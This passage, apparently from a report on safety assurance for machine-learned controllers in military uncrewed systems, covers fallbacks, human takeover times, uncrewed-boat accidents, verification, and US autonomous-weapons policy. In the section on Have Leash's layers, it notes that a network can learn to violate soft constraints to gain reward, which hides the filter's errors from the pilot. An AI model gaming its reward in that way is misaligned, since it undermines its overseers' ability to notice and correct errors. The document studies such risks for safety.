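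Designers also have to decide what happens to existing approvals when the link fails. Suppose it fails a minute after an operator approves an attack. The approval is still stored in the machine, but the target may have driven into a village, and the operator can no longer withdraw the approval. Cancelling all approvals when the link fails avoids this, and fits US Directive 3000.09's requirement about ending engagements that leave the commander's limits.

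If a lost link triggers the fallback, an enemy with a jammer can trigger it at will. If every wingman returns to base when it loses its link, one jammer can remove them all from the battle. A reasonable compromise is to cancel the wingman's permission to fire but let it continue tasks such as flying in formation or searching an area. This limits what the enemy gains by jamming and prevents an armed machine from acting on an approval that nobody can withdraw.

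### When the fallback gives control back

A latched system waits for a release condition before it returns control, while an *unlatched* one returns control as soon as the danger clears.

In the earlier braking example, the fallback took over when the vehicle was 7.28 units from an obstacle and moving at 3.7, while the learned controller was still commanding full acceleration. A latched fallback brakes until the vehicle stops, 0.43 units from the obstacle. An unlatched fallback brakes until the speed has fallen to 0.9, then calculates that the vehicle could accelerate for one more cycle and still stop in time. It returns control to the learned controller, the vehicle accelerates for 0.2 seconds, and the fallback has to brake again. The vehicle stops 0.035 units from the obstacle. Both versions prevent the collision, but the unlatched one loses most of the margin because it returns control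 while the learned controller is still commanding acceleration.

Frequent switching can also wear out actuators and interrupt other equipment. Hobbs and colleagues suggest requiring a larger margin for returning control than for taking it, or blending the two controllers' commands near the limit.

A latched system may release after a fixed time, at a particular position and speed, or when a human has assessed the problem and decides to release it. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a clear course. Some systems require a computer reset under human supervision.

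The fleet of 150 wingmen in the earlier example had 54 needless takeovers a day. If each wingman had to wait five minutes while a person reviewed the takeover, the fleet would lose four and a half flying hours a day. A wingman that had also lost its link would stay in its fallback until the link returned or its fuel ran out. The release condition therefore needs an automatic alternative to human review, which should also check that the machine is in a state covered by the learned controller's training.

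### Can a person take over in two seconds?

Most measurements of takeover time come from cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on drivers who take over from automation. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way. An analysis it cites puts the average at 2.72 seconds across 520 cases, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers need much longer than average. The studies it lists recommend giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds.

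The best comparison for a remote wingman operator is a NASA simulation with 16 active-duty drone pilots (Monk, Keeler and colleagues, 2020, *ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019) SC-228 WG 1.3 Results Outbrief*). The pilots received instructions from a collision-avoidance system on which way to turn, climb or descend. In a preliminary test, pilots who entered the manoeuvre themselves averaged about 4 to 9 seconds, depending on its type. NASA then had the software fill in the manoeuvre, so the pilots only had to click "Send". With this change, they averaged 2.89 seconds for the first instruction and met the five-second requirement 97 per cent of the time. For later instructions, they averaged 2.68 seconds and met the 2.5-second requirement only 70 per cent of the time.

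The two-second reaction assumed earlier for the wingman's safety pilot is therefore optimistic for a remote operator. The table estimates how often a person could act in time, assuming that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for data with a long tail. It uses the average of 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.1 seconds, which is typical of the studies Liang and colleagues list. It also shows the fastest group among their detailed examples, which averaged 1.88 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds.

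| Time the person has | Share acting in time, average case | Share acting in time, fastest group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1% | 9% |
| 1.5 seconds | 9% | 36% |
| 2 seconds | 28% | 64% |
| 5 seconds | 96% | over 99% |

If the loop leaves two seconds before the harm occurs, the person has less than that to act, because the data link and the aircraft's response also take time. They might take half a second, which leaves the person 1.5 seconds. If the aircraft alone needs two seconds to change its path, as assumed earlier, the person has no time to act.

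Alert people can be faster. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers. A safety pilot with a hand on the switch might do as well, which would often beat a two-second limit. That is still not reliable enough for a fallback that has to prevent a collision every time.

A person's first input also only begins the recovery. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied real journeys in cars with driver assistance and found 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about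 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

Drivers generally chose when to intervene, and many of these situations were probably not dangerous, so the 78.5 per cent is not a failure rate. Nor does it show whether the automation would have done better. But a wingman's separation limit still has to allow for similar delays, because the distance can keep shrinking after a person takes control.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

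A person with plenty of time may still accept a wrong recommendation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

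In the easier rounds, cadets changed a right answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for the public. These figures include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, almost the same rate as the public. That figure probably overstates their distrust. The analysis covers 516 trials, which is about the total number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so the figure seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

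The low rate for cadets suggests that training helps. But the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets may have differed in ways other than training. The experiment also did not test whether people notice a problem when the machine gives no warning, which a human fallback often has to do. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more over-reliance errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Improving a learned controller could therefore make its human supervisor less reliable.

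Trusting automation too little can be just as deadly as trusting it too much. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Aegis used conventional automation rather than machine learning.

### Three accidents with uncrewed boats

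On 7 August 2024, a 16-foot autonomous vessel struck a 27-foot rowing scull on the Patapsco River in Baltimore. The rower jumped into the water just before the collision, which destroyed the scull. The US Coast Guard found that the vessel was in a test that required its anti-collision system to be off, according to Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull*. A reduced crew was watching from another boat just north of the collision.

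Nobody has shown that a learned component played a part. The testers had removed an automatic protection and were relying on fewer people than usual to replace it.

The second accident happened on 23 June 2025 in a Californian harbour, where a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel during a US Navy exercise. The uncrewed vessel's engine started, and the vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The Navy command responsible told DefenseScoop that the vessel had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but did not answer when asked whether this came from a human or a technical malfunction (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

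The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes the command to a human participant, which goes further than the Navy's statement. The AI Incident Database's *U.S. Navy Unmanned Vessel Reportedly Capsized Support Boat After Receiving Inadvertent Command* (2026) lists the accident among incidents involving AI. The listing doesn't show that a learned component was involved, and none has been identified. A simple mechanical or electrical lock that disconnects the engine during towing would have prevented the acceleration, whatever the source of the command.

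The third accident happened in July 2025, during another naval test off California. Reuters reported that one drone boat stalled and, while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another boat hit its starboard side and vaulted over its deck. The Maritime Executive judged from the video that the stalled boat was probably a Corsair, made by Saronic, and the other was probably a GARC, made by BlackSea Technologies.

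An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both naval accidents resulted from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. Autonomy software may be hand-written, so this account does not establish that a learned component contributed to either accident.

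The July collision also shows that a stationary boat is not necessarily safe. That boat had stalled, but one that had stopped as a fallback would have been just as exposed. In a group, a boat that stops needs to warn the others, and they need to slow down or steer clear even if they receive no warning.

The Navy has continued to use both types. *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (Barrett, 2026) reports that US forces used three Corsairs to attack a submarine and ship maintenance facility in Iran. *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026) reports that in the same month the Navy confirmed the GARC's first live-fire training exercise.

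### Who should have final authority

If operators can switch protection off, they can act on intentions the designers did not foresee. Suppose a boat is guaranteed to keep a minimum distance from people in the water. Its operator cannot bring it alongside a drowning sailor without suspending that rule. The operator may also need to switch protection off after learning that a sensor has failed and that the protection is about to steer the boat into danger.

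A protection cannot guarantee anything if people can switch it off. Auto GCAS prevents an estimated 98 per cent of the ground collisions it is meant for. Suppose pilots switched such a system off for only 5 per cent of their flying hours, but those hours were low-level flights that carried 30 per cent of the collision risk. The system would then prevent only about 69 per cent of those collisions (0.98 × 70 per cent).

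The drone pilots in NASA's simulation mostly wanted to keep final authority. *UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting for the Airborne Collision Avoidance* (Smith, Rorie and colleagues, 2020) reports that the pilots rated automatic execution of collision-avoidance manoeuvres 2.5 out of 5 on average. They worried that the aircraft would respond in undesirable ways, although some would have accepted automatic execution with the pilot's prior approval. Their concern is reasonable, but leaving final authority with the pilot works only if the pilot is able to respond, and the F-16 student who passed out in 2016 was not.

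One compromise is NASA's arrangement, in which the software prepares the manoeuvre and the pilot authorises it. This preserves the pilot's authority but adds a delay of nearly three seconds, so it suits conflicts that the system detects early.

Auto GCAS uses a different compromise. It acts without the pilot's approval, but the pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre, choose a lower level of protection or switch the system off. It also alerts the pilot when a manoeuvre starts and ends, and records each one. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch was important in gaining pilots' trust. A stricter system without the switch might have given a better guarantee in theory, but it would have saved nobody if air forces had refused to install it.

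Designers can also reduce the need for the switch by building in the exceptions they can foresee. Auto GCAS does not intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, so pilots do not have to turn it off for those tasks and remember to turn it back on.

If an automatic fallback can stabilize the situation, it can act first and a human can decide afterwards. The wingman in the example takes about 94 seconds to fly once around its holding circle, far longer than the 5 to 15 seconds recommended for drivers, so its operator has time to decide whether to resume the mission. This is a much better use of a person than asking for a decision in two seconds, but it works only if the wingman can reach a backup set.

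An order to hold fire need not require the same authority as an order to lift a safety limit. An operator should be able to order a weapon to hold fire immediately, because delay could kill people. An order to ignore a geofence or a separation limit could require a second person's approval and expire after a few minutes. For a battery defending a city, an order to hold fire may also need a second approval. The learned controller should have no access to these settings, because otherwise its output could again override the rule.

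Anyone who disables a protection needs to replace it while it is off. According to Schuler, the NTSB recommended after the Lake Erie collision that NOAA match its remote monitoring to each vessel's actual autonomy, surroundings and mode of operation. For a test like the one in Baltimore, this could mean closing that stretch of river or adding lookouts before switching off the anti-collision system.

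## What evidence is required before a learned component is fielded

Before an air force sends an uncrewed wingman on operations, an official has to accept that it is safe enough. Flight tests and simulations provide part of the evidence, but they cannot show that a very rare failure is rare enough.

### Three billion clean hours

Suppose failures occur at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of flying n hours without a failure is then e^(−λn). After n clean hours, a tester can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, every rate that would have made such a run less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate that remains possible satisfies

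e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n

Regulators of civil airliners generally want catastrophic system failures to occur no more than once per billion flight hours on average. To show that by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 150 wingmen, each flying an hour a day, would take about 55,000 years to log that many hours. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

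An air force may accept more risk than an airline. If it tolerates one loss in 100,000 hours, it needs 300,000 hours without a loss to show that the aircraft meets that standard, which would take the whole fleet five and a half years to fly. It could hardly collect that evidence before fielding the aircraft, though it could do so afterwards.

Hobbs and colleagues estimate that testing autonomous control would take hundreds of billions of hours, but the work they cite, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), is about cars and gives its figures in miles. In its simplest case, American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the 3/n rule self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse. The figure for aircraft therefore comes from research on cars, though the calculation above leads to much the same conclusion.

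Testers need far fewer flight hours if they stage the dangerous situations. Suppose a lead aircraft turns sharply towards its wingman once in 1,000 flight hours. If testers stage 3,000 such turns and the wingman avoids a collision every time, they can be about 95% confident that it would fail in at most one in 1,000 turns, or once in a million flight hours. The result covers only that kind of turn, and only if the staged turns resemble real ones. A simulator can stage millions of turns, but the evidence is only as reliable as the simulator. Both methods require testers to identify the situations worth staging first.

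### From an accident to a requirement

Hobbs and colleagues drew up such a list for Have Leash, the hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies a wingman into formation. They used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, which works backwards from the losses people want to avoid.

The analysis began with five kinds of accident: death or injury, damage on the ground, damage to an aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure to achieve the mission's goals. The last is also a safety matter because a failed test means another flight with people on board.

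Six hazards can lead to these accidents. The aircraft may come too close to another aircraft or the ground, lose control, leave its airspace, manoeuvre violently enough to injure the pilot or damage the airframe, lose its data, or fail to carry out the plan. Negating each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the aircraft shall satisfy minimum separation requirements".

The analysts then drew a diagram of who sends what to whom and examined each signal. A signal can be unsafe if it is present when it should not be, absent when it is needed, sent too early or too late, or sustained for too long or too short a time. The method suits a learned controller because any of these can happen without anything breaking, and a network can command a collision while working exactly as its training shaped it.

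Here is one path through the analysis:

| Step | In Have Leash |
|---|---|
| Accident | Someone dies, or an aircraft is damaged or destroyed |
| Hazard | The wingman violates its minimum separation from the leader |
| Constraint | The wingman shall satisfy the separation requirement |
| Unsafe control action | The leader sends the wingman an inaccurate position report |
| Requirements on the leader | Monitor its sensors, check each value before sending it, and mark bad values as invalid |
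| Requirements on the wingman | Check that the report is reasonable, and follow a contingency plan if the error is too large |

A reasonableness check would catch a leader that appears to jump two miles, but probably not one whose reported position drifts by 100 feet. An accurate report can also mislead the wingman if it arrives late, because a leader flying at 800 feet per second covers 80 feet in a tenth of a second. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require that all parts of a report come from the same moment and that the wingman tolerate small delays.

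Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that writing the contingency plans for these requirements is a substantial task in itself, and they leave designers to set acceptable rates of missed dangers and needless interventions. Until those rates are set, a tester cannot determine whether the wingman meets the requirements.

The analysis also revealed a gap in the design before anyone had built it. A test engineer could have switched on the network when the wingman was already too close to the leader or the geofence for the filter to prevent a breach, so the team added a check that runs before the system engages.

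### Three layers of protection

Have Leash uses three protective layers. A filter corrects the network's commands to prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside the geofence. An envelope monitor tracks quantities such as speed, angle of attack and g, and hands control to the safety pilot when one crosses its limit. The safety pilot backs up the filter and can take over at any time.

The layers can interfere with one another. If the filter commands a turn that exceeds the envelope monitor's limits, the monitor will disengage the filter partway through avoiding a collision. The filter's manoeuvres must therefore stay within those limits by some margin, which Hobbs and colleagues do not specify.

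Only the safety pilot guards against violations of the soft constraints, such as staying out of the leader's jet wash. Another soft constraint is that, within 500 feet, the wingman should fly no higher than the leader, so that the safety pilot can keep the leader in view. During training, the network can learn to violate this constraint to gain other rewards, which would make it harder for the pilot to notice a mistake by the filter. Hobbs and colleagues require that the pilot be told that the filter does not enforce the soft constraints.

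The pilot's eyes are also the only source of information in the cockpit that does not depend on the position reports. The network, the filter and the monitor all receive the same reports, so an error in the leader's reported position can cause errors in both the network and the filter.

The test plan also separates the filter's performance from the network's. The team would first fly the filter with a scripted controller, which can aim at the leader as often as the testers like, because a well-trained network might do so too rarely to test the filter. The leader could be simulated at first, so that a failure would not cause a real collision.

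None of this would be enough to field an uncrewed wingman. Have Leash assumes daylight, clear weather, two aircraft, planned manoeuvres and no enemy, and Hobbs and colleagues describe its analysis as a subset of what an operational system would need. Several of its requirements also end with the safety pilot taking control. On an uncrewed aircraft, engineers would have to replace each pilot takeover with a fallback and supply evidence for that fallback.

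### Fitting the argument to the airworthiness rules

An assurance case is a structured argument for why this evidence should be persuasive. It starts from a claim and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one.

The US military judges aircraft against a handbook of airworthiness criteria, MIL-HDBK-516C. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, tried to fit a network with a safety filter to it. They identified an unstated assumption in the handbook, that engineers can verify the controller directly:

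verified controller + verified vehicle → safe aircraft

Nobody can do that for a complex network, so they proposed a different argument:

fewer proven properties of the controller + verified filter + fewer proven properties of the vehicle → safe aircraft

They reviewed the handbook's sections on system safety (14) and software (15) and found two criteria that ordinary methods could not satisfy for a network. Criterion 14.3.3 requires engineers to evaluate the software to eliminate hazardous events. Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan to verify every function of the integrated system.

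For both, the top claim is that the combined system stays safe even when the network outputs an unsafe command. The argument is that every command passes through the filter, which releases only commands that satisfy the safety constraints. This requires an algorithm that finds such a command in time, a correct barrier function for each constraint, and a mathematical analysis showing that the system can satisfy all the constraints at once.

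The barrier functions need the most evidence. Rowanhill and colleagues ask for a written specification of each constraint, vehicle models checked against more detailed simulations, a table of the largest disturbances, known delays, a mathematical derivation reviewed by other experts, and tests of corner cases. This structure shows a reviewer which claims depend on which evidence. If pilots later meet gusts stronger than those in the table, the reviewer can trace the consequences up to the barrier functions and the top claim, and withdraw approval until engineers have redone the work.

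Rowanhill and colleagues accept that their argument only partly satisfies criterion 14.3.3, because it covers only the hazards the filter prevents. In Have Leash, the filter prevents two of the six hazards: insufficient separation and leaving the airspace.

The argument is weaker still where it depends on information from outside the filter. In it, a command is safe if correctly carrying it out keeps the vehicle within its constraints, and faults are left to the handbook's standard methods. Those methods suit a broken sensor, but an image recogniser can report 400 feet when the true distance is 150 without being broken, so an inspection for faults may find nothing wrong. The wingman could then fly into its leader even though every step of the filter argument is valid.

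People also have to judge whether the constraint is right, because mathematics can show that the filter keeps the wingman 200 feet away but not that 200 feet is far enough. The evidence for that judgment is a specification, peer review and an authority's signature.

An assurance case can also become paperwork that confirms what its writers already believe. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, partly because its writers assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. The Nimrod had no learned component, but thousands of successful simulated flights could encourage the same assumption about a network.

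### Proving properties of the network itself

Engineers would rely less on the filter if they could prove that the network never gives a dangerous command. The best-known attempt at such a proof concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The system looks up its advice in a very large table, and researchers trained a set of networks to reproduce the table using much less memory.

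In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked 45 of these networks. Each network took five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scored five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. Its 300 inner units passed on positive values and replaced negative ones with zero.

A tiny network shows why the checking is hard. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and

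y = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2x)

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. Each unit can reach 1, so adding the two limits shows only that y is at most 2. The engineer gets a tighter bound by splitting the problem into two cases. When x is at least 0.5, the second unit is zero and y = 2x − 1, which is at most 1. When x is below 0.5, the first unit is zero and y = 1 − 2x, which is also at most 1. The two cases prove the claim for every x, including untested values.

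Each unit can double the number of cases to check, so 300 units could produce 2^300, or about 10^90. *Reluplex* considers a unit's cases separately only when it has to, which made many of the checks feasible. It proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, for inputs within specified ranges. It also disproved a property by finding a case in which a network changed its earlier advice when it should not have. At least one check timed out.

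Later tools settle most of these questions in seconds, and they can handle far larger networks if the property is narrow enough. By 2022, VNN-COMP, an annual competition for such tools, included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The tools had to check whether small changes to a given picture would change the classifier's answer, which is much easier than proving that the classifier is right about every picture.

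The number of weights is only part of what makes a network hard to verify. For a controller with a few inputs, engineers can define a range of situations, such as "closer than 500 feet and closing", and sometimes prove what the network will do in all of them. They have no formula for the set of all pictures that contain a farm truck, so they cannot formally state, let alone prove, that an image classifier never labels a farm truck as military.

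A proof for a controller may also cover only a single decision. A wingman makes thousands of decisions, each changing the next inputs. Small overestimates in the calculation grow with each step until the calculation can no longer rule out a collision. Rowanhill and colleagues judged in 2023 that direct verification of networks was still immature and that the computation it requires grows exponentially in the worst case. They expected it to become practical for many problems eventually, but wanted another method for fielding networks in the near term.

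Even a correct proof about a network may not hold when the network runs on the aircraft's computer. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) used rounding errors to construct images that fooled networks a verification tool had certified. Differences of a millionth could already turn some of the wins of Lockheed's dogfighting agent into losses. Engineers therefore need to verify the network as it will run on the aircraft's hardware.

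### What to show again after retraining

Developers will want to retrain a learned component whenever an opponent changes tactics or a test exposes a mistake. Retraining produces a different controller, even if the design and name stay the same.

When a learned component is retrained, its count of failure-free flight hours restarts from zero. If a fleet of 150 wingmen receives new weights every month, each version logs about 4,600 hours. Even if no failures occur, this shows only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,500 hours. Evidence about earlier versions may still be useful, but only if engineers can show that the change did not affect the behaviour in question.

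The advantage of a separate filter is that much of its evidence survives. What engineers have to show again depends on what they changed:

| Change | Evidence that can survive | Evidence needed again |
|---|---|---|
| New weights in the manoeuvring network | The filter's proof and the vehicle model | Mission performance, soft constraints, how often the filter intervenes, response times, any proof about the old weights |
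| New weights in an image recogniser | The filter's mathematics | Error rates in each set of conditions, and the error bounds the filter relies on |
| A heavier payload | Tests of parts that do not depend on the aircraft's motion | The vehicle model, the barrier functions and flight tests of the network |
| A larger separation distance | The vehicle model | The barrier function, whether the constraints are still compatible, and mission performance |

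A lower overall failure rate can hide new faults. Suppose engineers replay 10,000 recorded encounters, and the old version fails in 20 and the new one in 15. Ten of those 15 failures may be in encounters the old version handled correctly. An operator who has learned when to distrust the old version would not expect these new failures. Engineers should therefore compare the two versions case by case and examine every new failure before release.

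A network that keeps learning during operations is much harder to approve, because its weights may change after the last test. Freezing the weights before each release avoids this problem. Developers can still use data an aircraft records in flight to train the next version on the ground.

### What the authorities ask for

The January 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve every shot. Developers must show through realistic testing that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must end the engagement or ask the operator for further input. Software changes require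 regression testing, which checks that an update has not broken something that worked before.

A filter or a shield can enforce the limits on time and area, but the rest of the commander's intentions are harder to test.

Many weapons that can select and engage targets without further human input also need approval from senior Pentagon officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some types, including certain defensive systems under human supervision, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The review also doesn't cover learned components that don't count as autonomous weapons, such as a network that chooses how an unarmed wingman joins its leader, even though such a network could cause a fatal collision.

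Civil aviation has more detailed engineering guidance, but much of it does not yet cover learned controllers. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aircraft, have been working on a joint standard for machine learning since 2019. The document, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, was still a draft in 2025. Its first edition covers networks trained from labelled examples before they enter service. That would include an image recogniser but not an uncrewed wingman trained by reinforcement learning.

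In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency set objectives for systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and left reinforcement learning for later. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI. The agency does not certify military aircraft, but military authorities could use its methods.

British defence rules put more weight on named people and documented risks. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) turns the ministry's ethical principles for AI into directions for those who develop and use it, and assigns senior officers to oversee them. British military safety rules also require safety cases. The ministry's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which, like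 the American phrase, leaves someone to decide what the context requires.

### The 2027 US defence bill

Congress may put parts of the American policy into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the annual defence bill by 18 votes to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026). *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

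The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tried to make it more specific. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or stop it. The weapon would need fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, give its controllers enough data to monitor it, and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The text would also write the directive's review process into law.

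Some of these demands fit a learned component better than others. A developer can record a network's inputs and outputs, as Have Leash would, but has no readable logic to record. Manual control cannot serve as a fail-safe when an enemy has jammed the data link, so an uncrewed aircraft also needs an automatic fallback. A termination control can satisfy the wording of the demand but work too late to prevent harm.

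The proposed incident repository could be the most useful part. It would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are more common than accidents, so they can reveal a problem sooner. The repository would be much more useful if each entry recorded whether a learned component chose the action, handled perception or played no part. After the accidents with uncrewed boats off California, outsiders could not determine which of these was the case.

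The bill would require the Pentagon's office for operational testing to ensure that these weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Yet, as Liang notes, the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If both went through, the office would have more work and far less money, so it would probably have to test fewer systems, test them less thoroughly or take longer.

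The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and proposed a new military command for robotic and autonomous systems. But its text would ban the use of autonomy or AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and would also ban using either to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

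The House Armed Services Committee's version was less specific and required the Pentagon to update its directive while considering many of the same issues. Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the House draft for not strengthening requirements for human control. On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, so the text that the Senate wants to put into law may change.

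By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, while the Senate's had cleared only its committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Both chambers released new versions on 8 December (Aviation Week, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*, 2026). The new House text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has sections on the leadership of the operational test office, an alternative path for testing selected programmes, and autonomy requirements for uncrewed vessels. The bill was not yet law, and the June provisions will be binding only if the final act includes them.

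### Are the demands too slow or too vague?

Those who want faster fielding can point to how quickly adversaries adopt and change their systems. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) argues for safeguards but also warns that China and Russia are adopting military AI at an accelerating pace. Suppose an opponent changes its jamming every six weeks and each software update takes six months to approve. The wingman's software will always be about four changes behind the jamming it faces. People who depend on the wingman may die because of the delay, and test reports will not include those deaths.

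This is a good argument against repeating the whole approval after every update, but a much weaker one against the first approval. If reviewers approve the filter, the monitor and the fallback thoroughly, developers can update the network inside those limits with fewer checks. The X-62A team changed its software quickly because the aircraft's safety trips stayed the same. An image recogniser that decides what counts as a military vehicle still needs the whole approval after every update, even when the pressure to update it is greatest, because no separate limit can catch its mistakes.

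The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. Liang writes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" had no clear definition before the Senate took it up and still has none. According to Bloomberg Law, the Senate text would forbid lethal force without such judgment, so the reach of the ban depends on the undefined phrase. *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, announces a separate House bill whose sponsors also rely on the phrase.

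Another phrase in the Senate text, "sufficiently robust to minimize failures", has the same defect. A contractor with 300 flight hours without a failure has shown a failure rate below one in 100 hours, and one with 300,000 has shown a rate below one in 100,000 hours. Both could claim to have met the requirement.

Defenders of flexible wording are right that no single number suits every weapon. Five seconds to stop an attack may be ample for a drone circling a target but unworkable for a battery facing a ballistic missile. A law that set the same figure for both would either severely limit the battery's effectiveness or set too weak a requirement for the drone.

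A flexible law still allows exact requirements for each system. Before testing starts, the reviewing officials could require, for example, that an operator be able to stop a particular drone's attack within five seconds in at least 95 per cent of cases. Testers could show this with 95 per cent confidence by running 59 representative trials in a row without a failure. The officials could set similar figures for false identifications, breaches of separation and needless takeovers, and state the conditions in which each applies. Developers would then know when they had done enough, which would also reduce the delay.
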